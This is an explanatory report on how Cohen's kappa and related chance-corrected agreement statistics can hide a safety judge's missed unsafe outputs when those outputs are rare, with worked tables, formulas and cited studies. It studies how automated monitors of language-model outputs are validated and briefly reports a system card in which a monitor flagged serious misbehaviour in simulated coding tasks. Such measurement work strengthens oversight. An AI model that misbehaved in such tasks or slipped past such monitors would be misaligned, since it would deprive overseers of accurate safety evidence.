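# What chance-corrected agreement statistics hide when unsafe outputs are rare

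## What it means to check a safety judge against human labels

Chance-corrected agreement statistics, of which Cohen's kappa is the best known, measure how often two raters give the same label to the same items, after allowing for the agreement that guessing would produce. Researchers developed them for human raters, such as two neurologists reading the same patient records or two coders sorting the same newspaper articles. People who test the safety of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now often use another model to decide which outputs are unsafe. To show that this second model judges well, they ask humans to label some of the same outputs and report the kappa between the model's labels and the human ones.

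When few outputs are unsafe, a judge can miss most of them and still match the human labels almost every time. Correcting for chance only partly fixes this problem.

A "judge" here is whatever gives the safe/unsafe verdicts being checked. It is usually a language model with grading instructions, but sometimes a smaller classifier or a person. A "reference label" is the label used to check a verdict. It usually comes from human raters, and it can be wrong.

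### Why evaluators use automated judges

The main reasons for using an automated judge are cost and volume. Expert human graders set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive, according to *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026), a report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The best automated grader in the report did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), a paper on safety training, gives consistency as another reason.

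*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses automated labels for about 2.46 million outputs. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran the model through 54,218 simulated coding tasks and had an automated monitor grade the results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.063% of tasks. At five minutes per task, one person would need about 4,500 hours, more than two working years, to read all of the results. Reading a random 500 would take a week, but the sample would have a nearly three in four chance of containing none of the 34 flagged tasks.

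*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) says that safety evaluation at scale depends almost entirely on judges of this kind, which is not much of an exaggeration. But the judges make mistakes, and the literature reviewed in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) converges on the view that they are unstable measuring instruments. Most evaluation pipelines still treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them only roughly, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). The judge's errors then carry over into the model's evaluation results.

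### What the check should establish

*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, follows the usual procedure. Eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 outputs, a 5% sample, and the judge (OpenAI's GPT-4o) agreed with them at an average kappa of 0.64. The results for the remaining outputs depend on the judge, so relying on them assumes that it matches human judgment there as well as it did on the sample.

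That argument requires the checked outputs to resemble the unchecked ones and the definition of "unsafe" to stay the same. Some validations don't meet the first condition. *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, for example, supports its judge with a figure of "over 80% agreement" from earlier work on other outputs. The second condition matters because judges may not follow a new definition. Alloula and colleagues tested this by giving judges altered safety definitions. In one benchmark, the judges changed 5% of their verdicts on average, although applying the new definition faithfully required changing more than 15%, as Reynolds (2026) reports in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*. A judge can therefore match human labels closely because its built-in sense of danger happens to coincide with the policy in force at the time.

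Even where both conditions hold, "did what people would have done" is vague. It could mean that the judge gives the same verdict as people on most outputs, or that it finds most of the unsafe ones. When unsafe outputs are rare, a judge can do either one without the other.

### The two-by-two table

Everything that follows comes from four counts. Take *n* outputs, each with a verdict from the judge and a reference label, and sort them like this:

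| | Reference: unsafe | Reference: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | *a* | *b* |
| **Judge: safe** | *c* | *d* |

"Unsafe" is the positive class throughout. Cell *c* holds the misses (false negatives), which are unsafe outputs that the judge labels safe, and cell *b* holds the false alarms (false positives), which are safe outputs that it labels unsafe. Some authors put the reference in the rows, which swaps *b* and *c*, so it helps to check the headings before copying a formula.

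| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (*a* + *c*) / *n* | share of outputs that are unsafe |
| Observed agreement | (*a* + *d*) / *n* | share of outputs on which judge and reference match |
| Recall, or sensitivity | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags |
| Specificity | *d* / (*b* + *d*) | share of safe outputs that the judge passes |
| Precision | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | share of flagged outputs that are unsafe |

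Observed agreement is the share of all outputs on which the judge and the human labels match, so when 98% of outputs are safe, nearly all of it comes from cell *d*. Recall is the share of unsafe outputs that the judge flags, so *d* does not affect it.

### Three judges with the same agreement

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 outputs, 20 of them unsafe according to the reference. Three judges label them. Each matches the reference on 980.

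Judge N never flags anything:

| Judge N | Reference: unsafe | Reference: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 0 | 0 |
| **Judge: safe** | 20 | 980 |

Judge H finds half of the unsafe outputs and raises as many false alarms as it has misses:

| Judge H | Reference: unsafe | Reference: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 10 | 10 |
| **Judge: safe** | 10 | 970 |

Judge M misses only two, at the price of 18 false alarms:

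| Judge M | Reference: unsafe | Reference: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unsafe** | 18 | 18 |
| **Judge: safe** | 2 | 962 |

Their rates look like this:

| | Observed agreement | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge N | 98% | 0% | 100% | undefined (no flags) |
| Judge H | 98% | 50% | 99.0% | 50% |
| Judge M | 98% | 90% | 98.2% | 50% |

Judge N labels every output safe, so its 98% score is just the share of outputs that are safe. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would score 99.9%. Judge H flags 20 outputs, which matches the number that are unsafe, but it misses 10 of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 10 safe ones. Because these errors cancel in the total, an evaluator who wanted only the rate of unsafe outputs would get exactly the right answer.

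Judge N is an extreme case, but Reynolds came across something close to it. In a small pilot a language model graded 54 outputs, and its agreement with Reynolds's own labels ran from 66.7% to 98.1% depending on the kind of label. Most of those figures were about what a grader would get by always giving the commonest label. On the outputs that Reynolds had marked as a safety risk, agreement was zero. (The 54 outputs came from only 18 test items and the reference labels were provisional, so this is an illustration and no basis for an estimate.)

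An agreement figure alone doesn't show whether a judge's errors are misses or false alarms. In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, the judge matched the manual safety verdict on 269 of 300 items, or 89.7%. That figure would be the same whether all 31 mismatches were misses or all 31 were false alarms.

### Correcting for chance

Suppose two raters each label a random 2% of outputs unsafe without reading them. The probability that both label a given output unsafe is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and the probability that both label it safe is 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so they agree on about 96% of outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, they would agree on about 961, and on average they would both label fewer than one unsafe.

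This is why statisticians stopped trusting raw agreement. In their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio work through a similar case with a 95/5 split. Two raters would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so raters who agree on 90% of items have done worse than chance. Chance agreement also depends on the number of categories. Raters who guess evenly agree half the time with two labels but only a third of the time with three, so raw percentages from different labelling schemes are hard to compare.

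The remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce and rescale what remains:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is observed agreement and $A_e$ is expected agreement, the share that would occur by chance under the coefficient's assumptions. The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

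Subtracting expected agreement can reverse a ranking. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compared one safety judge with the human labels in two datasets. Observed agreement was 91.9% on the first and 93.0% on the second, but kappa was 0.84 on the first and 0.77 on the second. Solving the kappa formula for $A_e$ gives an expected agreement of about 50% for the first dataset and 70% for the second. Expected agreement is generally higher when one label dominates, which lowers kappa for the same observed agreement.

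The formula doesn't specify how to calculate chance agreement, and most of the history of these coefficients is a dispute over how to do it. A coefficient from 1954 by Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein assumed that a guessing rater uses every category equally often. Scott (1955) pointed out that adding categories nobody would use could inflate it. Scott's own coefficient, pi, estimates the chance rates from both raters' pooled labels. According to Gwet's *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* (2015), Cohen (1960) objected that pooling ignores each rater's own habits, so kappa calculates expected agreement from the two raters' separate label rates. The choice sometimes makes little difference. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two coders agree on 70 of 100 utterances, which gives 0.40 for the 1954 coefficient, 0.34 for pi and 0.35 for kappa.

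Krippendorff, who worked in content analysis, later reformulated chance correction in terms of disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of raters and tolerates missing labels. Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008 in response to complaints in the medical literature of 1990 that kappa could be low when agreement was high. AC1's estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one class becomes rare.

The names are confusing. Fleiss (1971) extended Scott's pi to more than two raters and called the result kappa, and this same coefficient became standard in computational linguistics in the late 1990s under the name "kappa". A paper that reports "kappa" for three annotators may well mean something other than Cohen's kappa.

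### The Landis and Koch scale

A kappa of 0.64 means little to most readers, and many papers therefore translate it into words. The words nearly always come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair |
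| 0.00–0.20 | slight |
| below 0.00 | poor |

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary". They offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patients into four grades by how certain the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. The neurologists agreed on 43% of the Winnipeg patients. Landis and Koch did not base the cut-offs on any study of consequences, such as how many wrong diagnoses to expect at a "substantial" kappa.

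*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable model behaviour, reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and human annotators and calls it "substantial", citing Landis and Koch. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses the same word for kappas of 0.71 and 0.74 on a balanced sample of 80 items. Readers can't tell from that word how many unsafe outputs either judge missed. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints the Landis and Koch scale next to a variant by Altman, who replaced "substantial" with "good". More usefully, it also notes that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for.

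### Reliability and accuracy

Kappa and related statistics measure reliability, or how much raters agree. Measuring accuracy, or whether the judge is right, requires a reference that we are prepared to treat as correct. *Day 3*, a set of lecture slides on content analysis, makes the same distinction. It says that comparison with a "gold" standard establishes accuracy, and mentions training automated procedures as a typical use.

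Reliability matters for accuracy because raters who contradict each other cannot all be right, but it does not guarantee accuracy. Artstein and Poesio observe that two witnesses who share a prejudice may agree perfectly on something false.

An agreement coefficient stays the same when its two raters are swapped. If the judge and the reference are swapped in judge M's table, 36 outputs are unsafe and the judge flags 20, 18 of them correctly. It now misses 18 unsafe outputs instead of two, so recall falls from 90% to 50%, but observed agreement, kappa and the other coefficients above don't change. When a judge is checked against a reference, this symmetry discards the information about which of the two made the mistake, though it makes sense for comparing two doctors of equal standing.

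Papers on safety judges often treat the two questions as one. *DailySafe* presents its evaluator's 269 matches out of 300 as "reliability", although the matches are with manually verified verdicts. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* separates the two questions, and its results show why this is necessary. Three differently worded versions of the same judge agreed with one another at a mean kappa of 0.75. The final automated labels agreed with a single human rater on 69% of about 105 outputs, with a kappa of 0.57. The judge matched the rater on 35 of the 38 outputs that the rater had labelled as compliance with the request, but on only 5 of the 27 labelled as safe help.

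## Computing Cohen's kappa and seeing how rarity moves it

To compute Cohen's kappa for a judge, an evaluator needs the observed agreement and the rate at which each rater labels outputs "unsafe". For the judge this rate is (*a* + *b*) / *n*, and for the reference it is the prevalence, (*a* + *c*) / *n*.

### Kappa for judges N, H and M

Judge H flags 20 of the 1,000 outputs, and 20 outputs are unsafe according to the reference, so both rates are 0.02.

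1. Judge and reference match on 10 + 970 outputs, so observed agreement is 0.98.
2. Expected agreement is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608, as in the earlier example of random labelling.
3. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0192 / 0.0392 = 0.49.

Judge M flags 36 outputs, so its flag rate is 0.036. Expected agreement is 0.036 × 0.02 + 0.964 × 0.98 = 0.9454, and kappa is 0.63. Judge N flags nothing. Its expected agreement is 0 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98 = 0.98, which equals its observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

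| | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge N | 0.98 | 0.9800 | 0 | 0% |
| Judge H | 0.98 | 0.9608 | 0.49 | 50% |
| Judge M | 0.98 | 0.9454 | 0.63 | 90% |

Here kappa does separate three judges that observed agreement could not tell apart, and it ranks them in the order that most evaluators would want. To see where the differences come from, it helps to rewrite the formula in terms of disagreement:

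$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - A_o}{1 - A_e}$$

All three judges disagree with the reference on 2% of outputs. Random labelling at each judge's own flagging rate would produce disagreement on 2% of outputs for judge N, 3.9% for judge H and 5.5% for judge M. Judge M gets the highest kappa because it flags the most outputs, which raises the disagreement expected by chance.

Computing kappa requires at least four decimals of expected agreement. Rounding judge M's expected agreement to 0.95 changes its kappa to 0.60, and the error grows as unsafe outputs get rarer.

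### A formula in the four counts

An evaluator can skip the rates and compute kappa directly from the table. Multiply the numerator and the denominator of the usual formula by *n*². The numerator becomes

$$(a+b+c+d)(a+d) - (a+b)(a+c) - (c+d)(b+d) = 2(ad - bc)$$

since almost every term cancels. The denominator, $1 - A_e$, is the probability that random labels disagree. That happens when the judge's label is "unsafe" and the reference label "safe", or the other way round, so after the multiplication it equals (*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*). Hence

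$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)}$$

For judge H this gives 2(9,700 − 100) / (19,600 + 19,600) = 0.49, as before.

The denominator is never negative, so kappa has the same sign as *ad* − *bc*. This difference is positive exactly when the judge flags a larger share of the unsafe outputs than of the safe ones. It is zero when the two shares are equal and a flag therefore carries no information about whether an output is unsafe.

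Kappa can therefore be negative even when agreement is high. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes a table in which two raters agree on 90 of 100 items. In this report's terms, the judge flags five safe outputs and misses all five unsafe ones. With *a* = 0, *b* = *c* = 5 and *d* = 90, kappa is −0.05.

Judge N's zero is also a general result. Xie points out in *Agree or Disagree?* that kappa is 0 whatever the observed agreement if one rater uses a single label throughout. This is because *ad* and *bc* are then both zero.

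If both raters give every output the same label, the denominator is also zero and kappa is undefined. This can easily happen in a safety validation. At a prevalence of 2%, a random sample of 100 outputs has a 13% chance of containing no unsafe outputs. On such a sample, kappa is 0 if the judge flags anything and undefined if it doesn't, so it gives no information about how well the judge finds unsafe outputs.

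### High agreement with a low kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described two ways in which kappa departs from what most people expect of an agreement measure, and called them paradoxes. One is that kappa can be low although the raters agree on nearly everything. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate it with two sets of 100 items:

| | Classes about even | One class dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters choose "yes" | 40 | 80 |
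| Only rater A chooses "yes" | 9 | 10 |
| Only rater B chooses "yes" | 6 | 5 |
| Both raters choose "no" | 45 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Expected agreement | 50% | 78% |
| **Kappa** | **0.70** | **0.32** |

The dominant class here is "yes", whereas in safety work it is "safe". This difference doesn't affect kappa, which stays the same when the two labels are swapped for both raters.

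The explanation lies in expected agreement. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the two raters' "unsafe" rates. A little algebra gives

$$A_e = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1)$$

If either rater splits the items evenly between the two labels, expected agreement is one half. If both raters favour the same label, expected agreement is higher. Warrens (2014) states this result in *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* and proves that, for a fixed level of observed agreement below 100%, kappa strictly decreases as expected agreement rises.

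When unsafe outputs are rare, the judge and the reference both label almost everything "safe", and expected agreement approaches 1. At judge H's label rates it is 0.96, so kappa rises from 0 to 1 over the last four percentage points of observed agreement. At the same label rates, each additional percentage point of disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.26, compared with 0.02 if the classes were evenly split.

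The same magnification makes kappa sensitive to small changes in the data. Suppose someone rereads one of judge H's ten misses and finds that the judge had flagged it. Correcting that one output in 1,000 raises kappa from 0.49 to 0.53. In a table with 490 outputs in each agreeing cell and ten in each disagreeing one, the same correction raises kappa from 0.960 to 0.962. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens explain in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that when the classes are very uneven, small changes in the data change kappa a lot, so its standard errors are typically large.

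In *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) discuss two rheumatologists who looked at pairs of X-rays from 46 patients to see whether joint damage had progressed. The original study gave no raw counts, so de Vet and colleagues made up counts that roughly reproduce its results. When the rheumatologists knew which X-ray came first, both saw progression in 33 patients and neither did in five. When they didn't know the order, both saw it in 13 and neither did in 25. Either way, they agreed on 38 of the 46 patients (82.6%). But kappa was 0.45 with the order known and 0.63 without it, because knowing the order led the rheumatologists to report progression in 80% of patients instead of 37%, which raised the agreement expected by chance from 53% to 69%.

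*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme case. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. One evaluator put all 57 under "individual", and the other two put 53 and 51 there. Observed agreement was 84%, but a version of kappa for three raters was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 1. Like judge N, the evaluator who used only one label has a two-rater kappa of exactly 0 with each of the others.

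The problem also affects research on language-model judges. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, warn that kappa and similar measures can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge does well on that class. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, left kappa out of their check on human annotators for this reason and reported other coefficients. In one of their samples, both annotators put the same label on 183 of 200 pairs of answers.

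### Higher kappa when the raters' label rates differ

Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox concerns raters who use the labels at different rates. Intuitively, a pair like that should get a lower score than a pair with similar habits. Kappa can go the other way, as in these two sets of 100 items, again from Shankar and Bangdiwala:

| | Similar label rates | Different label rates |
|---|---|---|
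| Both raters choose "yes" | 45 | 25 |
| Only rater A chooses "yes" | 15 | 35 |
| Only rater B chooses "yes" | 25 | 5 |
| Both raters choose "no" | 15 | 35 |
| Rater A's "yes" rate | 60% | 60% |
| Rater B's "yes" rate | 70% | 30% |
| Observed agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Expected agreement | 54% | 46% |
| **Kappa** | **0.13** | **0.26** |

Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, works through the same two tables and argues that most researchers would expect the opposite ranking. But kappa's ranking follows from the formula for expected agreement. In the right-hand column, one rater mostly chooses "yes" and the other mostly "no", so the product in the formula is negative and expected agreement drops below one half. This lower expected agreement makes kappa higher for the 60% of items on which the raters agree.

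Warrens proved a general version of this in *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010), and the 2014 paper gives a stronger result for two labels. For the same observed agreement, kappa is lowest when both raters favour the same label, higher when one rater splits the items evenly, and highest when they favour opposite labels. In Warrens's examples, all with 80% agreement, the kappas are 0.52, 0.60 and 0.62 respectively. Warrens adds that raters rarely favour opposite labels in practice, since researchers tend to use experts or train their raters first. When most reference labels are "safe", a safety judge would have to flag more than half of all outputs to favour the opposite label.

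Di Eugenio and Glass, quoted in *QADI as a New Method and Alternative to Kappa for Accuracy Assessment*, call the two effects the prevalence problem and the bias problem. "Bias" here means that the two raters use a label at different rates, not that either is prejudiced.

### Separating prevalence from bias

The table of raters with different label rates has a weakness as an illustration, because the balance between the two classes changes along with the bias. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993) introduced two indices that separate the effects:

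$$PI = \frac{a - d}{n} \qquad\qquad BI = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

The prevalence index, PI, is 0 when the raters agree on as many unsafe outputs as safe ones, and close to −1 when nearly all outputs are safe. PI is calculated from both raters' labels, so it differs from prevalence. Judge H's table, for example, has a prevalence of 2% and a PI of −0.96. The bias index, BI, is the judge's "unsafe" rate minus the reference's. It is positive when the judge has more false alarms than misses.

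The raters' label rates are easy to express in these terms. Since $2p_1 - 1 = PI + BI$ and $2p_2 - 1 = PI - BI$, their product is $PI^2 - BI^2$, and expected agreement is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + PI^2 - BI^2)$. Putting that into the definition of kappa gives Byrt, Bishop and Carlin's identity:

$$\kappa = \frac{PABAK - PI^2 + BI^2}{1 - PI^2 + BI^2}$$

PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) is $2A_o - 1$, where $A_o$ is the observed agreement. For judge H, observed agreement is 0.96 and chance agreement is 0.9216, so PABAK is 0.92 and kappa is (0.96 − 0.9216) / (1 − 0.9216) = 0.49.

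The identity shows both paradoxes. Unless agreement is perfect, kappa falls as PI moves away from 0 in either direction, and rises as BI moves away from 0. The identity contains only the squares of PI and BI, so kappa doesn't depend on whether the judge flags too much or too little.

How much does bias matter when unsafe outputs are rare? Keep *a* = 10 and *d* = 970 from judge H's table, and divide the 20 errors differently:

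| False alarms | Misses | BI | Kappa | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.490 | 50% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.492 | 100% |
| 0 | 20 | −0.02 | 0.492 | 33% |

So the bias effect is tiny here, about 0.003. At 98% agreement the most that bias can ever add to kappa is about 0.01. But look at the recall column. One of these judges finds every unsafe output and another misses two thirds of them, and their kappas are identical. (The number of unsafe outputs differs between the rows, since it is *a* plus the misses.)

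BI can't be larger than the share of outputs on which the raters disagree, and that share must be small when both raters rarely choose "unsafe". More even classes leave room for more disagreement. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's tables, the raters disagree on 40% of items and PI is 0.20. Kappa is 0.17 when the disagreements are split 20/20, and 0.24 when they are split 35/5, which gives a BI of 0.30. But even with even classes, bias has little effect on kappa if the raters rarely disagree. At 98% agreement and a PI of 0, moving from a 10/10 split to a 20/0 split changes kappa only in the fifth decimal.

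Judge M has a higher kappa than judge H (0.63 versus 0.49) almost entirely because it agrees with the reference on eight more unsafe outputs. Judge M's errors are lopsided, with 18 false alarms and two misses, but this bias accounts for less than 0.001 of the gap.

### Kappa as a function of recall, specificity and prevalence

PI and BI describe a finished table. They mix up how good the judge is with how many unsafe outputs it happened to see. To pull these apart, treat the reference as correct and write π for prevalence, *Se* for recall (sensitivity) and *Sp* for specificity. The judge then flags a share *q* of all outputs:

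$$q = \pi\,Se + (1 - \pi)(1 - Sp)$$

The four cells of the table, as shares of all outputs, are $a = \pi\,Se$, $b = (1-\pi)(1-Sp)$, $c = \pi(1-Se)$ and $d = (1-\pi)Sp$. Substituting them into the formula with *ad* − *bc* gives

$$\kappa = \frac{2\pi(1-\pi)(Se + Sp - 1)}{\pi(1-q) + (1-\pi)q}$$

Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, drew attention to how strongly kappa depends on true prevalence. A judge with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 shows how strongly. The table follows it through 100,000 outputs at different prevalences:

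| Prevalence | Unsafe outputs flagged | Misses | False alarms | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 94.5% | 0.74 |
| 5% | 4,500 | 500 | 4,750 | 94.8% | 0.61 |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 95.0% | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 4,995 | 95.0% | 0.03 |

In every row, the same judge misses one unsafe output in ten and wrongly flags one safe output in twenty. As unsafe outputs become rarer, observed agreement rises a little, but kappa falls from "almost perfect" to "slight" on the Landis and Koch scale.

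Kappa falls because the judge raises about 5,000 false alarms whether the outputs include 1,000 unsafe ones or 100. As unsafe outputs become rarer, the false alarms come to outnumber the correct flags, by more than fifty to one in the last row, so the judge's flags land mostly on safe outputs, much as random flags would. Once prevalence is far below the false-alarm rate, kappa is roughly $2\pi(Se + Sp - 1)/(1 - Sp)$, so halving the prevalence roughly halves kappa.

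At low prevalence, kappa therefore depends much more on false alarms than on misses. At a prevalence of 1%, the same judge has a kappa of 0.25. If it caught every unsafe output, its kappa would rise to 0.28. If it still missed one unsafe output in ten but cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, its kappa would rise to 0.62. Kappa can therefore hide large differences in recall. If judges H and M kept their recall and specificity but only 0.1% of outputs were unsafe, judge H would still miss half of the unsafe outputs and judge M a tenth, but their kappas would be 0.08 and 0.09.

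Kappa doesn't always fall as unsafe outputs become rarer. A judge with no false alarms keeps a respectable kappa however rare unsafe outputs are. With a recall of 40%, for example, its kappa approaches 0.57. But with any false-alarm rate above zero, kappa eventually falls toward 0.

So far the reference has contained no errors. Gwet calculated kappa for two raters who both make mistakes, each with a recall and specificity of 0.90. They agree on 82% of items at every prevalence, but kappa falls from 0.64 at 50% prevalence to 0.39 at 10% and 0.07 at 1%. Against an error-free reference, one such rater would get a kappa of 0.80 at 50% prevalence and 0.14 at 1%. Errors in the reference therefore lower kappa further, at least if the two raters err independently. Thompson and Walter caution that they may not. If a judge and a human make errors on the same outputs, they will agree more often than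 Gwet's calculation predicts.

In 1981, Grove and other psychiatric researchers advised against using kappa for conditions with a prevalence of 5% or less. Langenbucher and colleagues, who report this advice in *Kappa and base rates*, object that it would prevent researchers from testing the reliability of diagnoses in most samples of the general population. It would also rule out kappa for many random samples of chatbot outputs.

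### Why a kappa from a balanced sample does not carry over

Sources disagree on how many positive cases a reliability study should contain. A university teaching page, *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, suggests balancing positives and negatives, because an uneven split lowers kappa even when percentage agreement stays the same. Thompson and Walter recommend running the study on a population in which the condition is about as common as it will be in use. Thompson and Walter are right if the reported kappa is meant to apply in use. Balancing the sample gives a higher and steadier kappa, but it measures agreement on a mix of outputs that the judge won't see in use.

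The difference can be very large, and the kappa from a balanced sample doesn't show its size. When exactly half of the outputs are unsafe, the long formula simplifies to *Se* + *Sp* − 1. *Chain of Risk* reports a kappa of 0.71 on its balanced sample. If "balanced" means that half of the items were unsafe, recall and specificity add up to 1.71, but the kappa doesn't show how that total divides between them. At a prevalence of 1%, a judge with perfect recall and a specificity of 0.71 would have a kappa of 0.05, while one with a recall of 0.71 and perfect specificity would have a kappa of 0.83.

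An evaluator who knows a judge's recall and specificity can put them into the formula with the prevalence expected in use to calculate the expected kappa. This assumes the judge performs as well on the new outputs as on the old ones. Thompson and Walter warn that the quality of measurement can vary, and a judge tested on blatant cases may well do worse on subtle ones.

Rarity can even reverse which of two judges looks better. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 outputs, 83 of which violate a policy. Judge A catches 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms. Judge B catches only 47 but raises 69 false alarms. Collot and colleagues don't report kappa for them, but it follows from the counts, and the formula extends it to other prevalences:

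| Prevalence | Judge A (recall 76%, specificity 85%) | Judge B (recall 57%, specificity 92%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 8.3% (the actual sample) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.11 |

An evaluator choosing by kappa would pick judge A on a balanced sample but judge B on Collot and colleagues' actual sample, where B misses 36 of the 83 violations and A misses 20.

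## Deciding whether a low kappa is an artefact or a warning

In *Effects of prevalence on observer agreement*, Burn, Pritchard and Whay describe how five observers and their trainer scored 80 working donkeys in India on measures including heat stress and gait. Every observer agreed with the trainer on at least 98% of the donkeys for each of these two measures, but kappa was 0 for both. The trainer had seen heat stress in none of the donkeys and an abnormal gait in 98% of them. Burn and colleagues leave open whether the observers were bad at spotting the rare condition or had almost no chance to show that they were good at it.

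An evaluator who finds 98% agreement and a kappa near zero for a safety judge has to decide whether the low kappa is an artefact of how rare unsafe outputs are or a warning about the judge. The judge may be fine if it is an artefact, but may be missing most of the unsafe outputs if it is a warning.

The counts behind the figures often help to decide this. For heat stress the trainer used only one label, so kappa would have been 0 or undefined whatever the observers did. For gait, 98% of 80 donkeys presumably means 78, so two walked normally. An observer who recognised even one of those two, and still agreed with the trainer on 98% of the donkeys, would have had a kappa of at least 0.49. No observer came close to that, so all five must have called both donkeys abnormal. The zero for gait therefore does reflect observers' mistakes, though only on two animals.

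### The case for an artefact

People who call the low kappa an artefact argue that the raters gave the same label nearly every time, so a measure of agreement should be high, and if it isn't, the measure is flawed. Feinstein and Cicchetti called the effect a paradox for this reason. Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, makes it a rule that if raters strongly agree in any sense one can think of, the scoring method must give them a high coefficient. Kappa, Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha all break this rule when one class dominates.

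Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, make a more basic objection to how kappa, pi and alpha define chance agreement. They argue that these statistics assume raters who guess on purpose and as much as possible. Judge H and its reference, for example, agree on 98% of outputs, and kappa attributes 96.08 percentage points of that to chance. But people who read each output before labelling it guess only on the hard cases, if at all, not on 96% of outputs. On this view, kappa counts a great deal of real agreement as chance.

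One reply is that expected agreement need not describe how raters behave. It is also a baseline, the agreement that two unrelated sets of labels would reach with the same rates of safe and unsafe labels. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether the raters guessed. If unrelated labels would agree 96.08% of the time, 98% agreement is only weak evidence that the raters can tell safe from unsafe, however carefully they read. Much of the dispute is about whether expected agreement should describe guessing by raters or serve as a baseline.

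### The case for a warning

Vach took the opposing view in a 2005 paper titled *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*. Krippendorff defended this view with an example in a 2013 reply to Zhao, Liu and Deng, which Gwet quotes. Two doctors give a new test for a rare disease to the same 1,000 people. Each doctor diagnoses one person, but not the same person. They agree on 998 people (99.8%), but kappa is −0.001. Krippendorff called such a test "totally unreliable" because the doctors never agreed that anyone was ill.

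Gwet was "outraged" by this argument, and one of his replies reverses the example. Suppose the disease is very common and each doctor finds one healthy person among 1,000, but again they pick different people. Kappa is still −0.001, although the doctors now agree on 998 diagnoses of disease. Gwet takes this as proof that the low value has little to do with how good the test is. But in both examples the doctors can't agree on who belongs to the rare class, which is the ill in the original and the healthy in the reversed one. Kappa treats these failures as equal, but whether they are equally serious is a medical question.

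Gwet also argues that detecting a rare trait is a separate topic from agreement, and that the odds ratio (*ad*/*bc* in the two-by-two table) is the right statistic for it. The odds ratio is 1 if flags carry no information and rises as they become more informative. For the two doctors it is (0 × 998) / (1 × 1) = 0, the lowest possible value. So the test scores no better on the statistic Gwet prefers for detection than it does on kappa.

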